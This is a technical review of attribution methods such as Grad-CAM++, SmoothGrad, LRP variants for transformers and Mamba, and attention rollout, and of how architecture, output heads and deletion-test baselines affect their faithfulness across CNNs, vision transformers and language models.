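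In practice, S·g is usually small. Lerma and Lucas found most values between −0.2 and 0.15 for a sample image on VGG-16, so α stays close to one half. Grad-CAM++ is then almost the same as Grad-CAM with the negative gradients removed, and the two methods performed nearly equally in Lerma and Lucas's tests.

The coefficient becomes unstable when S·g approaches −2, because its denominator approaches zero. If a channel's activations sum to −4, a gradient of 0.49 gives a denominator of 0.04 and a coefficient of 25, while a gradient of 0.51 gives −0.04 and −25. A tiny change in the image can therefore turn a large positive weight into a large negative one, while Grad-CAM's weight would hardly change.

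Lerma and Lucas found coefficients as extreme as −1,398,101 and 559,240 on VGG-16, so the denominator can get close to zero even in a network without attention layers. These extremes should do little damage on VGG-16, though. Its feature maps come out of a ReLU, so S is never negative and S·g can only reach −2 if g is negative, in which case the formula for w(k) multiplies the coefficient by zero. Transformer feature maps contain negative values, so S can be negative when g is positive, and the extreme coefficient then affects w(k).

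### Dense attention or the output head?

Nishankar and colleagues reran the stability test on 100 images for all eight networks. The table shows the Max-Sensitivity scores from that rerun (lower is more stable) and the operations that follow the chosen feature map in the standard public code. A map is undefined if it has the same value everywhere.

| Network | From the map to the class score | Grad-CAM, median | Grad-CAM++, median | Grad-CAM++, worst image | Undefined Grad-CAM++ maps |
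|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Pooling, linear | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Swin-B | Pooling, linear | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.6 | 0 |
| PVT-v2-B2 | Pooling, linear | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.7 | 0 |
| MobileViT-v2 | Pooling, linear | 0.20 | 0.22 | 1.7 | 0 |
| MaxViT-S | Pooling, normalisation, linear, tanh, linear | 0.25 | 0.77 | 11.5 | 78 |
| ViT-B/16 | Attention, MLP, normalisation, linear | 0.24 | 2.03 | 523 | 12 |
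| EfficientViT-B1 | 1×1 convolution with activation, pooling, two linear layers with normalisation and activation between | 0.89 | 0.71 | about 23,000 | 16 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | As B1 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 70 | 10 |

As on ViT-B/16, extreme images dominate the Grad-CAM++ average on EfficientViT-B1, where one image alone lifts the mean to 276.

Nishankar and colleagues attribute the problem to dense attention. In their account, when every token can influence every other, the S·Y‴ term combines many contributions of varying sign and can cancel the 2Y″ term, which brings the denominator close to zero. Attention within windows would reduce the number of terms in the sum and keep the denominator away from zero.

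This account has several problems. S is a sum over the whole channel in every network, regardless of how its attention works, and the usual closed form never computes a third derivative. Gradients with respect to a feature map also depend only on what comes after it. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.maxvit* has no attention after MaxViT's final map, and according to a Hugging Face model card, the layer used in the benchmark returns this map before pooling. Attention can therefore change the activations in that map, but it can't couple positions in the derivatives.

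Swin-B's attention is global rather than local in the last stage, which is the stage that matters here. Its windows and final grid both measure 7×7 tokens, so every token attends to every other. Attention is equally dense in the last stage of PVT-v2, which doesn't shrink its keys and values. Yet Grad-CAM++ is as stable as Grad-CAM on both networks.

The output head explains this better. When pooling and one linear layer directly follow the map, S·g equals the classifier weight times the channel's mean, which is the channel's contribution to the class score. Swin-B has 1,024 final channels, and a single channel is unlikely to contribute as much as −2. ViT-B/16 uses attention instead of pooling. If a patch receives 30% of the class token's attention rather than an equal share of 1/196, its S·g is about 59 times as large, provided the other terms stay the same. Values near −2 then become much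 more likely. In this account, the only attention that matters is between the chosen layer and the score.

Grad-CAM++ fails on MaxViT for a somewhat different reason. Pooling comes directly after MaxViT's map, so the gradient is the same at every position, and plain Grad-CAM works well. Layer normalisation then rescales the pooled vector to a standard spread, so doubling the whole vector barely changes the result. The Grad-CAM values before the ReLU therefore add up to about zero, whatever the class score is. Grad-CAM++ drops the channels with negative gradients, so its values no longer have to add up to about zero. If the remaining channels add up to a negative number at every position, the final ReLU leaves an empty map. That could explain the 78 undefined maps, though nobody seems to have checked.

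Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) also argue in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* that the readout matters more than the architecture family. On images of semiconductor wafers, Grad-CAM had deletion scores (lower is better) between 0.43 and 0.53 on two CNNs and a small Swin, so the Swin behaved like a CNN. A small ViT scored 0.21 with attention rollout. This is only weak evidence for the output-head explanation, because the ViT was tested with a different method and the order of the networks reversed when Jia and colleagues blurred pixels instead of setting them to zero.

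Swapping the heads would show whether the output head causes the instability. Researchers could freeze MaxViT-S and ViT-B/16, train a new linear classifier on the average of each network's final patch vectors, and run Grad-CAM++ on those vectors. If the method became stable, the head was the cause, because the dense attention would not have changed. They could also add a class token to a frozen Swin-B, which should make Grad-CAM++ unstable if the output-head explanation is right. Recording S·g for every image would show whether Grad-CAM++ does worst on images with values near −2.

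### The collapse on linear attention

Plain Grad-CAM also fails on EfficientViT. Nishankar and colleagues measured how much feature strength varies across the final 7×7 map. Over 20 images, the variation relative to the mean was 0.29, compared with 0.56 for Swin. They conclude that linear attention spreads information over the whole grid and flattens the features, which makes Grad-CAM form a sharp peak in the wrong place.

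Flat features can produce a sharp peak. If the weighted sums in four cells are −0.3, −0.2, −0.1 and 0.1, the ReLU removes the first three, and rescaling raises the last to the top of the scale. The benchmark's sparseness scores fit this, since Grad-CAM maps are more concentrated on EfficientViT-B2 (0.75) than on Swin-B (0.46). But flatness alone doesn't put the peak in the wrong cell. If the features went straight to pooling and a linear layer, Grad-CAM would give each cell's exact contribution, however flat the map was.

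EfficientViT's head doesn't have that form. A 1×1 convolution and a nonlinear activation come before the pooling, so the same feature can raise the score in one cell and have no effect in another. Grad-CAM averages the gradients across cells and loses these differences, as it did in the CNNs of Draelos and Carin. MobileViT-v2 also has global attention whose computation grows linearly with the number of tokens, but pooling directly follows its final map. Grad-CAM's peak fell inside the box on every image with that model, so linear attention alone isn't enough to cause the collapse.

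Applying Grad-CAM one step later in EfficientViT, at the output of the 1×1 convolution and its activation, would test this. If the map's peak returned to the object, the head would be responsible for the misplaced peak. If it didn't, a small classifier could be trained to distinguish object cells from background cells in the final feature map, using the outlines in ImageNet-S as labels. If the classifier failed, that would suggest that the features themselves had lost the object's location, as Nishankar and colleagues believe.

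### Noise and grids in pixel gradients

Saliency maps use the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel, which has to pass through every layer rather than depending on one feature map. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and the gradient is the slope of the piece that contains the image. Deep networks have many small pieces, and neighbouring ones can have very different slopes. Draelos and Carin attribute the "white noise" look of pixel gradients to this effect, known as shattered gradients.

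Other patterns come from how a network divides up the image. If a filter three pixels wide moves along a row two pixels at a time, every second pixel falls under two placements of the filter and the others fall under one. When all weights and later gradients are equal, the gradient at every second pixel is therefore twice as large as at its neighbors, although no pixel is more important than another. The effect is more extreme in ResNet-50's downsampling shortcuts, where a 1×1 filter moves two positions at a time in each direction and skips three quarters of the grid.

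Gradient maps from a ViT can show a different grid, with 14×14 visible squares, because the model applies the same linear map to every 16×16 patch. The pixel gradients in each patch are a mixture of the same set of templates, in proportions that depend on the gradient of that patch's vector. These proportions differ between neighboring patches, so the pixel gradients can jump at the border.

Swin adds borders between attention windows. Nishankar and colleagues saw window-aligned texture in its gradient maps but did not measure it. They also suggest that the borders cause VarGrad's extreme instability on Swin-B. This is doubtful as a full explanation, because in their own results VarGrad scores 16.4 on ViT-B/16, which has no windows, and only 3.1 on MaxViT-S, which has them. The square blocks in Grad-CAM maps come from enlarging the 7×7 grid instead, and they also appear on PVT-v2.

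### What SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients repair

With F for the class score and ε for the random noise, SmoothGrad's average over N noisy copies of the image x is

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/N) · Σᵢ ∇F(x + εᵢ).

With many noisy copies of the image, the average of their gradients approaches the gradient of a smoothed score, which is the average of F over those copies. Averaging N copies reduces random variation by a factor of √N, so 50 copies reduce it about sevenfold. A pattern at fixed pixel positions, such as the alternation from a strided filter, appears in every copy's gradient, so averaging doesn't remove it.

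Integrated Gradients deals with saturation. Suppose that a score rises with a feature x until x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the feature produced the whole score. Integrated Gradients also counts the gradients along the straight line from a baseline x′, often a black image, to the real image:

IG(x) = (x − x′) · ∫₀¹ ∇F(x′ + t·(x − x′)) dt.

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average gradient is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 · 0.5 = 1. In general, the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′). But a pixel that equals the baseline gets zero attribution, so with a black baseline, black objects disappear from the map. The images along the path are also dimmed copies of one picture, and averaging over them may remove less noise than averaging over random copies.

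Nishankar and colleagues' box test suggests that noise is a larger problem than saturation on several transformers. On PVT-v2, SmoothGrad raised the raw gradient's hit rate from 62% to 92%, while Integrated Gradients raised it only to 64%. ViT-B/16 shows the same pattern. On EfficientViT-B2, both methods did far better than the raw gradient's 66%, so the scores don't show which problem is larger there.

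## Why do attention and state-space layers need their own attribution rules?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through a network one operation at a time, whereas Grad-CAM uses only the last few operations and a pixel gradient reduces the whole network to a single slope. LRP divides the class score among the inputs of the last operation, then divides each share among the inputs of the operation before, until it reaches the pixels or words. Each kind of operation therefore needs a rule for dividing. The standard rules suit the convolutions and ReLUs of a CNN, but on a transformer or a state-space model they can produce shares that add up to zero or to several times the class score.

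### Dividing up a score

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, built the method around conservation: the relevances in every layer must add up to the score. In a linear layer, input i has activation a(i) and reaches output k through weight w(i,k). Each output passes its relevance back in proportion to what each input contributed:

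R(i) = Σₖ [ a(i)·w(i,k) / Σₕ a(h)·w(h,k) ] · R(k).

Take a layer with two inputs, 2 and 1, and two outputs, y₁ and y₂, and let the class score be 2·y₁ − y₂.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions to y₁ | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Contributions to y₂ | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| Relevance passed back from y₁ | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Relevance passed back from y₂ | −6 | 1 | −5 |
| Relevance of the input | −2 | 5 | 3 |

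The score is 2·4 − 5 = 3, and the input relevances also add up to 3. Input 1 has the larger activation, but it mostly feeds an output that lowers the class score.

Conservation doesn't guarantee a sensible explanation. Bach and colleagues point out that splitting the score among the inputs in proportion to the absolute size of their contributions also adds up correctly, but gives every input the same sign as the score.

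Input×Gradient, which multiplies each input by its gradient, gives the same −2 and 5 here. More generally, if multiplying all inputs by t multiplies the output by tᵐ, Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions implies that the Input×Gradient values add up to m times the output. Linear layers and ReLUs have m = 1, apart from biases, which contribute to the output but aren't attributed to any input. Batch normalisation in a trained ResNet uses fixed statistics, so it is linear too. Several operations in transformers and state-space models don't have m = 1.

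### Where conservation fails in a transformer

Layer normalisation subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Doubling the vector doesn't change the result, so m = 0. For example, the vector (3, 1) has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so it becomes (1, −1). Suppose the score is twice the first output, so it equals 2. A small change to either input leaves the output at (1, −1), so both gradients are zero and both inputs get zero relevance, even though the difference between them determines the score.

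*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) proves that a fraction ε/(Var + ε) of the relevance survives this step, where Var is the variance of the vector and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and the usual ε of one millionth, about one millionth survives. The same property made the Grad-CAM values on MaxViT add up to about zero.

Input×Gradient errs in the other direction on attention layers, where the relevances can add up to more than the score. Suppose that a class token attends to two patches whose values would give scores of 4 and 0 on their own. Their matches with the token's query are 1.10 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so the score is 3. Input×Gradient counts the 3 that arrives through the values, but it also counts the inputs' effect on the attention weights, once through the keys and once through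 the query. Ali and colleagues show that, for centred inputs, the excess is twice the covariance between the matches and the values. Here the excess is about 1.65, so the relevances add up to about 4.65 instead of 3. Heads that attend most to the strongest evidence therefore get too much relevance.

### Freezing attention or tracing it

Ali and colleagues fix both steps by treating part of the computation as constant. They freeze the standard deviation in layer normalisation. The score in the example above then becomes x₁ − x₂, and the relevances are 3 and −1, which add up to 2 as they should. They also freeze the attention weights, so the first patch gets 0.75 · 4 = 3 and the second gets 0. Running Input×Gradient on the partly frozen network gives the LRP result in a single backward pass.

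An insertion test on text evaluated the repairs by starting from "unknown" tokens and restoring words instead of patches. On film reviews from the SST-2 dataset, plain Input×Gradient scored 0.847. Freezing only the attention weights raised this to 0.855, freezing only the normalisation to 0.907, and freezing both to 0.908. On the longer reviews of IMDB, freezing attention alone lowered the score from 0.920 to 0.911. Most of the loss in attribution quality on these transformers thus came from normalisation rather than attention.

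Frozen weights have a cost, though. The explanation covers what a head moved but not why it attended there, since the query gets no relevance at all. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, pass relevance through the attention weights as well. They divide the relevance of each product of weight and value equally between the two factors. For the softmax, with inputs x(i), outputs s(i) and incoming relevance R′(i), their rule is

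R(i) = x(i) · [ R′(i) − s(i)·Σⱼ R′(j) ].

In the two-patch example, the values and the attention weights get 1.5 each. The softmax rule passes 1.10 · (1.5 − 0.75 · 1.5) ≈ 0.41 to the matches, and the remaining 1.09 is lost. Achtibat and colleagues accept this loss because a softmax with all inputs at zero still produces equal weights, so part of its output doesn't come from its inputs. They keep the frozen standard deviation for normalisation.

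The table compares the two approaches. For LLaMA and the ViT, it shows the area between two curves, one for removing the least relevant parts first and one for removing the most relevant first. Random scores give an area of about 0, and higher is better. For the other two models, the table shows the share of questions for which the highest-scoring token is in the correct answer.

| Model and data | Frozen attention | AttnLRP |
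|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2-7B, film reviews | 1.72 | 2.50 |
| LLaMA 2-7B, next word on Wikipedia | 7.85 | 10.93 |
| Flan-T5-XL, question answering | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, question answering | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet, both with the γ-rule | 6.06 | 6.19 |

Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model: a small router sends each token to a few of several MLPs and weights their outputs with a softmax. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the large gain on Mixtral to these extra nonlinear steps. The size of such gains also depends on the baseline. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations applied the rules from Ali and colleagues only to the attention blocks, not the MLPs.

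On the ViT, the choice of attention rule hardly matters. Frozen attention without the γ-rule scored 2.53, so the γ-rule produces nearly all of the improvement. This rule replaces each weight w in a linear layer with w + γ·max(w, 0), which emphasises positive contributions and reduces noise. Achtibat and colleagues found strong gradient noise in ViTs but no visible noise in language models, although the two share most of their design. SmoothGrad, which had the best average rank in the Pointing Game, scored −0.04 on this ViT, no better than random.

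AttnLRP does better on language models than frozen attention, although it conserves less relevance. In an ablation in *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026), it retained 0.29 of the relevance, compared with 0.82 for frozen attention. Conservation is therefore useful for finding broken rules but a poor way to rank rules that work. Neither approach accounts for everything in the input. According to *Revisiting LRP*, earlier versions of LRP for transformers ignore the position vectors, which also breaks conservation.

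### Windowed and linear attention

The published AttnLRP rules cover only standard attention, so the software applies generic rules to designs such as Swin and EfficientViT. Nishankar and colleagues left results from these generic rules out of their benchmark, but the HiLRP study tested the rules on 100 images. Attribution sums are expressed as multiples of the class score, so a sum of 1 matches the score exactly.

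| Network | Fallback, sum | Fallback, peak in box | HiLRP, sum | HiLRP, peak in box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| PVT-v2-B2 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.97 |

The Pointing Game checks only where an attribution map is highest, so it doesn't reveal the failure when a map's values sum to zero. A single unrepaired normalisation layer can cause this failure without the software reporting an error.

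HiLRP breaks every kind of attention into four operations: linear maps, products of two activations, normalisations or gates, and reordering. Dividing tokens into windows only reorders them, so Swin needs no new attention rule. In linear attention, HiLRP freezes the denominator, just as Ali and colleagues freeze the standard deviation. The attributions still sum to only 0.13, where 1 would be exact and the fallback gives 0. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this shortfall to the γ-rule in the early convolutional layers.

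Better evidence for HiLRP comes from Shapley values, which measure the average effect of adding an image segment over many random orders. On EfficientViT-B2, HiLRP's rank correlation with them was 0.42, compared with 0.08 for Grad-CAM. On Swin-T the two methods were about equal, at 0.53 and 0.52. EfficientViT has a final 7×7 spatial map, on which the benchmark ran Grad-CAM, so the HiLRP paper is wrong to attribute Grad-CAM's failure to the lack of one. The four operations still don't cover MobileViT-v2, which normalises over the whole spatial map at once.

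### Three repairs for Mamba

Mamba's layers have no softmax attention, but they multiply activations by other activations in three places. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) shows that each of these multiplications breaks conservation.

The SiLU activation multiplies x by σ(x), a number between 0 and 1 that grows with x. At x = 2 the output is 1.76, but Input×Gradient attributes 2.18 to x because the gradient also includes the change in σ(x). MambaLRP treats σ(x) as a constant, so its attribution equals the output of 1.76.

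The state update has the same problem at every token. In the simplified form from the first section, h(t) = (1−g)·h(t−1) + g·x(t), suppose the old state is 2, the input is 4 and the gate is 0.5. The new state is 3, of which 1 comes from the old state and 2 from the input. If the gate also rises by 0.1 for each unit of x, Input×Gradient adds (4 − 2) · 0.1 · 4 = 0.8, so the attributions sum to 3.8 instead of 3. The next token's update can add another error. MambaLRP treats A, B and C as constants at every step, so the layer behaves like a linear recurrence for the input being explained.

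Finally, Mamba multiplies the result by a gate that depends on the input. If the two factors are 3 and 2, their product is 6, but Input×Gradient assigns 6 to each factor, for a total of 12. MambaLRP assigns each factor half of the product's relevance, as AttnLRP does for products in attention. Treating one factor as a constant would also keep the total at 6, but it did worse in tests.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested the repairs with the area between removal curves. On the film reviews, with a Mamba of 1.4 billion parameters, MambaLRP scored 1.25, compared with 0.96 for LRP with only the normalisation repaired. On Vim-S, a vision model that reads image patches as a sequence through Mamba layers, the score rose from 2.55 to 4.72. Plain Input×Gradient scored −0.02 there. They also left out one repair at a time:

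| Repairs in use | Mamba-130M, film reviews | Vim-S, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.98 | 4.72 |
| Without SiLU | 1.94 | 4.62 |
| Without gate | 1.72 | 4.02 |
| Without state update | 0.58 | 0.14 |

The state-update repair is the most important. On Vim-S, using the other two repairs without it scored far lower than LRP with only the normalisation repaired, which scored 2.55. The two versions also treat convolutions differently, which may explain some of the gap, but the result suggests that making only some of the repairs can be worse than making none.

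### Rules for newer designs

A hybrid language model alternates attention layers with state-space layers. LRP works on one operation at a time, so researchers could combine the two sets of rules for such a model. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues note that their gate rule applies wherever a model multiplies two branches. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) defines rules for the basic tensor operations that the software records during a forward pass. A new layer needs no rule of its own if it consists of operations that already have rules.

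Choosing rules still takes some work. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) applied LRP to three models of gene activity in cells. It used the AttnLRP rules for the models based on Pythia and scGPT, but not for the one based on Gemma 2. With rules chosen for each model, LRP was the most faithful method on all three. The choice that mattered so much for Mixtral can be unimportant elsewhere. In another model, which predicts how cells respond to interventions, replacing AttnLRP with frozen attention in one component barely changed the ranking of genes (correlations of 0.999 and 0.946).

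Specialised rules also make architectures harder to compare. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compared attribution maps with human eye-tracking data, using Grad-CAM and related methods for CNNs, a form of LRP for ViTs, and MambaLRP for Vision Mamba. On natural images, the Mamba maps covered nearly the same area as human gaze but hardly correlated with its intensity. On medical images, the agreement was good. Since the method changed along with the network, the differences between architectures could come from either.

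### Attention rollout

Attention weights seem to offer a way around all these rules, because the model computes them anyway. Attention rollout combines them across layers. Let A(ℓ) be the attention matrix of layer ℓ, averaged over its heads, and let I be the identity matrix, which represents the residual connection. Starting from R(0) = I,

R(ℓ) = ½ · (A(ℓ) + I) · R(ℓ−1),

and the map is the class token's row of the final matrix.

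Rollout is stable because it averages nonnegative numbers that add up to one in each row, without using gradients or dividing by quantities near zero. But repeated averaging also flattens the map. Suppose that in the first 11 layers of ViT-B/16 every token attends equally to all 197 tokens, and that in the last layer the class token attends only to patch P. Each layer halves the share that a token keeps of its own original content, so after 11 layers about 0.05% remains and the rest is an even mixture of all tokens. P ends up with 0.53% of the final map and every other patch with 0.51%.

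The factor of ½ is also a guess. If attention adds only a short vector to a long residual stream, the tokens mix much less than rollout assumes. This helps explain why rollout had the best stability on ViT-B/16 while its peak landed in the object's box barely more often than a random point. Rollout did better in a deletion test on wafer images, but Achtibat and colleagues measured a faithfulness of only 1.31 on ViT-B/16, compared with 6.19 for AttnLRP. On LLaMA 2, rollout scored below random on both datasets.

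### Do attention weights explain the output?

The debate over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions began with recurrent text models that had a single attention layer. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace found that these weights agreed only weakly with gradients and with the effect of removing words. They could also often find very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged, and they concluded that the original weights don't explain the prediction.

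Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that choosing new weights separately for each example is too easy, because a real model must produce all its weights with the same parameters. They trained whole models to make similar predictions with different attention, which was harder than choosing weights for each example. They also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one wrong. This answers the argument from alternative weights, but doesn't address the finding that attention weights agree only weakly with the effects of removing words.

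Attention weights in transformers can also mislead because a large weight on a token with a tiny value vector contributes almost nothing to the layer's output. One remedy, which *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) examines, is to multiply each weight by the length of the transformed input vector. Attention weights are also the same whichever class is being explained. Weighting them by the gradient for the chosen class fixes this, and in tests by Achtibat and colleagues it raised attention rollout's score from 1.31 to 2.60 on the ViT and from −3.49 to 9.79 on LLaMA's Wikipedia task. The 9.79 is higher than the 7.85 for LRP with frozen attention, so attention can be quite informative when combined with gradients.

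Attention weights accurately describe how attention moves information, but much of the computation happens in the MLPs, so an explanation of the output has to cover them too. Achtibat and colleagues used AttnLRP to trace how the language model Phi-1.5 completes "Ice bears live in the" with "Arctic". They found an MLP neuron in layer 17 that responds to text about cold. When they switched it off and amplified a neuron for sweets, the model's completion had the bears living in a candy store. An attention map could not have identified these neurons, because it only covers the attention step.

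### Outlier tokens and registers

An attention map can mislead even as a description of where a ViT attends, because a token doesn't always represent its own patch of the image. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues found that in large ViTs with enough training, a few tokens, usually in uniform background areas, develop vectors with far larger norms than the rest and attract much of the attention. Probes recovered the patch's position and pixels less well from these tokens than from normal ones, but they recovered the class of the whole image better. The models apparently reuse uninformative patches to store information about the whole image.

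A bright spot on empty sky can therefore correctly show the attention weights even if the sky is irrelevant. Darcet and colleagues added a few extra tokens, called registers, which correspond to no patch and are not used in the output. When they trained models with registers, the outliers moved out of the image tokens and the attention maps became much smoother. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues avoided the retraining in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025). They traced the outliers to a small set of neurons and shifted those neurons' high activations to an extra, untrained token while the model was running.

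Achtibat and colleagues mention a simpler remedy for rollout, which is to filter out the strongest activations before combining the layers. This makes the map less noisy but leaves the network unchanged, so background tokens still hold information about the whole image that the filtered map no longer shows.

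## Is the difference caused by the architecture, the training or the test?

Output heads, attention layers and unsuitable propagation rules explain many failures of attribution methods. But networks with different architectures usually differ in their training too. Researchers also often use different methods to explain each network, and the same deletion test can disturb one network more than another. Any of these differences could change a score even if the architecture had no effect, so a good experiment changes one factor and holds the others fixed, though few studies do this completely.

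### The same explanation method on every network

Jia and colleagues tested the hypothesis that an explanation is more faithful when the method directly reads the operations that produce the network's decision. Attention rollout is more direct in this sense than Grad-CAM, which infers importance from gradients. The researchers trained four small networks, each three times with different random seeds, to sort 64×64 images of semiconductor wafers into eight kinds of defect and "no defect". They ran the deletion test on about 200 images per trained copy, setting the removed pixels to zero.

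ViT-Tiny with rollout averaged 0.211 (lower is better). With Grad-CAM, Swin-Tiny, DenseNet-121 and a ResNet-18 with added attention modules scored between 0.432 and 0.525. ViT-Tiny was the least accurate classifier, but its lead was about as large on the 140 maps that all four networks classified correctly, so its lower accuracy doesn't explain the lead. The next table gives deletion scores for one trained copy of each network.

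| Network and its method | Own method, zeros | Random pixel order, zeros | RISE, zeros | Own method, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ResNet-18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

Jia and colleagues included Swin-Tiny to separate the effect of attention from the effect of how a network produces its output. Swin uses attention but, like a CNN, averages over a spatial grid at the end. Its score was closer to those of the CNNs, and Jia and colleagues conclude that the spatial grid makes Swin compatible with Grad-CAM. But this compatibility is rather weak. Grad-CAM barely beat a random order on Swin and ResNet-18 and did worse than random on DenseNet-121, so the three networks are alike mostly in that Grad-CAM was uninformative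 about them.

RISE provides a better control because it doesn't use a network's internals, so it works the same way on every network. With RISE, all four networks scored between 0.091 and 0.130, so nearly the whole gap disappeared. This is good evidence that the gap came from how methods were paired with networks, and that the CNNs were no harder to explain than the ViT. However, RISE covers parts of the image with zeros, and the deletion test also removes pixels by setting them to zero, which gives RISE an advantage that it might not have on other tests.

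Resolution may explain part of Grad-CAM's failure. Swin's final grid for a 64×64 image has only 2×2 cells, and the standard versions of both CNNs shrink the image by the same factor. A map with four cells can't single out a thin scratch, whereas rollout on ViT-Tiny scores 256 patches. Jia and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation by running Grad-CAM on ViT-Tiny, where it scored 0.492, about the same as a random order. But they used the last encoder layer, where a ViT's patch gradients are zero, and an example in their paper shows a blank map, so the control may have tested an empty map. Averaging the rollout map down to a 2×2 grid would be a simple way to find out how much of rollout's lead comes from resolution.

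The result also didn't hold when Jia and colleagues tested pretrained networks on photographs of industrial products, using a single seed. RISE scores there ranged from 0.656 to 0.938, and finer masks didn't reliably improve them. Among the networks' own methods, ResNet-18 with Grad-CAM now had the best score (0.413) and ViT-Tiny with rollout had the worst (0.770), even though the ViT's maps overlapped most with the real defects.

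DenseNet-121's score of 0.938 suggests a problem with the test. The task had two classes, good and defective, and all the test pictures showed defective products. An average probability of 0.938 over the whole deletion curve is possible only if the network still classifies the picture as defective when most of it is black. If a network treats black areas as damage, even an excellent map can get a bad deletion score.

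### What networks do with missing pixels

The wafer results also change when the removed pixels are replaced differently. With blurred pixels instead of zeros, ResNet-18 moves from third place to first and ViT-Tiny from first to third. Jia and colleagues call this a reversal, although ViT-Tiny still does slightly better than Swin-Tiny. Zero stands for the background on a wafer map, so setting a pixel to zero removes the local evidence. Blurring leaves a trace of the defect, which may be why all four scores are high. The networks and their maps are the same in both tests, so only the replacement can explain the new order.

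A CNN always needs something in place of the removed pixels, and its filters respond to the edges and corners of a black square as they would to any other pattern. When researchers drop a ViT's tokens instead, the remaining tokens keep their position vectors, which encode their places in the image, and the softmax divides the attention among them. If the class token gave three patches weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the second patch is dropped, the first and third get about 0.71 and 0.29. If the patch is blacked out instead, it still produces a token that can receive attention. Swin and similar designs normally need a complete grid, so token dropping doesn't work for every vision transformer.

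In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues measured the effect of removing patches from 10,000 ImageNet pictures. They blacked out 16×16 patches for ResNet-50 and dropped the corresponding tokens for ViT-S, a network of similar size. When half of the patches were removed at random, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which resemble the pattern of black squares. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first. Once a quarter of the image was gone, they were largely unrelated to the original picture. ViT-S kept most of its predictions for much longer, and when one changed, the new class was usually related to the old one.

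A deletion score also depends on how the network reacts to the replacement pixels, so a bad explanation can score well. If a network's probability falls steadily from 0.9 to 0 as any quarter of the image is blacked out, every map, even a random one, gets an area under the curve of about 0.11, which looks excellent.

Comparing each attribution map with a random order of pixel removal on the same network removes part of this bias. On the wafer maps, random orders scored between 0.475 and 0.508, so the four networks were about equally sensitive to scattered black pixels. Rollout's lead of 0.26 over random therefore doesn't come from the ViT being unusually fragile. But rollout removes pixels in 4×4 blocks, and a black block may disturb a network more than scattered black pixels do, so a random order of whole patches would be a fairer baseline.

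The experiment by Jain and colleagues changes both the architecture and the method of removing patches at once, so it doesn't show that ViTs cope well with black pixels. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a ViT that correctly detects a brain tumour but predicts "healthy" once black patches cover irrelevant parts of the scan, although the tumour is still visible.

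To measure the bias, Sridhar and colleagues compare how often the network predicts each class on masked and on complete images:

bias = Σ over classes c of q(c) · ln( q(c) / p(c) ),

where q(c) is the share of masked images that the network assigns to class c, and p(c) is the share for complete images. For example, a shift from an even split between two classes to 80% and 20% gives a bias of about 0.19. On one set of medical images, the bias of a ViT with black patches was 0.170. Masking the patches in the attention layers, which is close to dropping the tokens, lowered it only to 0.150. This is hard to reconcile with the view in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* that ViTs can discard tokens without causing missingness bias.

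Sridhar and colleagues got better results with a much simpler correction. They left the network unchanged and trained a linear layer on its class scores to make the corrected prediction for a masked image match the original prediction for the complete image. The bias fell to 0.009. This measure only compares overall class frequencies, which the correction could match without getting individual images right, but accuracy on masked images also rose. Much of the distortion therefore seems to be a systematic push towards certain classes, which a linear layer can largely undo without changing the architecture.

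*Back to the Baseline* (2025) compares rankings of attribution methods under nine different replacements for the removed pixels. Rankings from deletion tests depended too much on the replacement to be reliable on either a ResNet-50 or a ViT. Rankings from insertion tests were fairly stable on the ResNet but less so on the ViT, possibly because of the ViT's architecture or the image alterations during its training.

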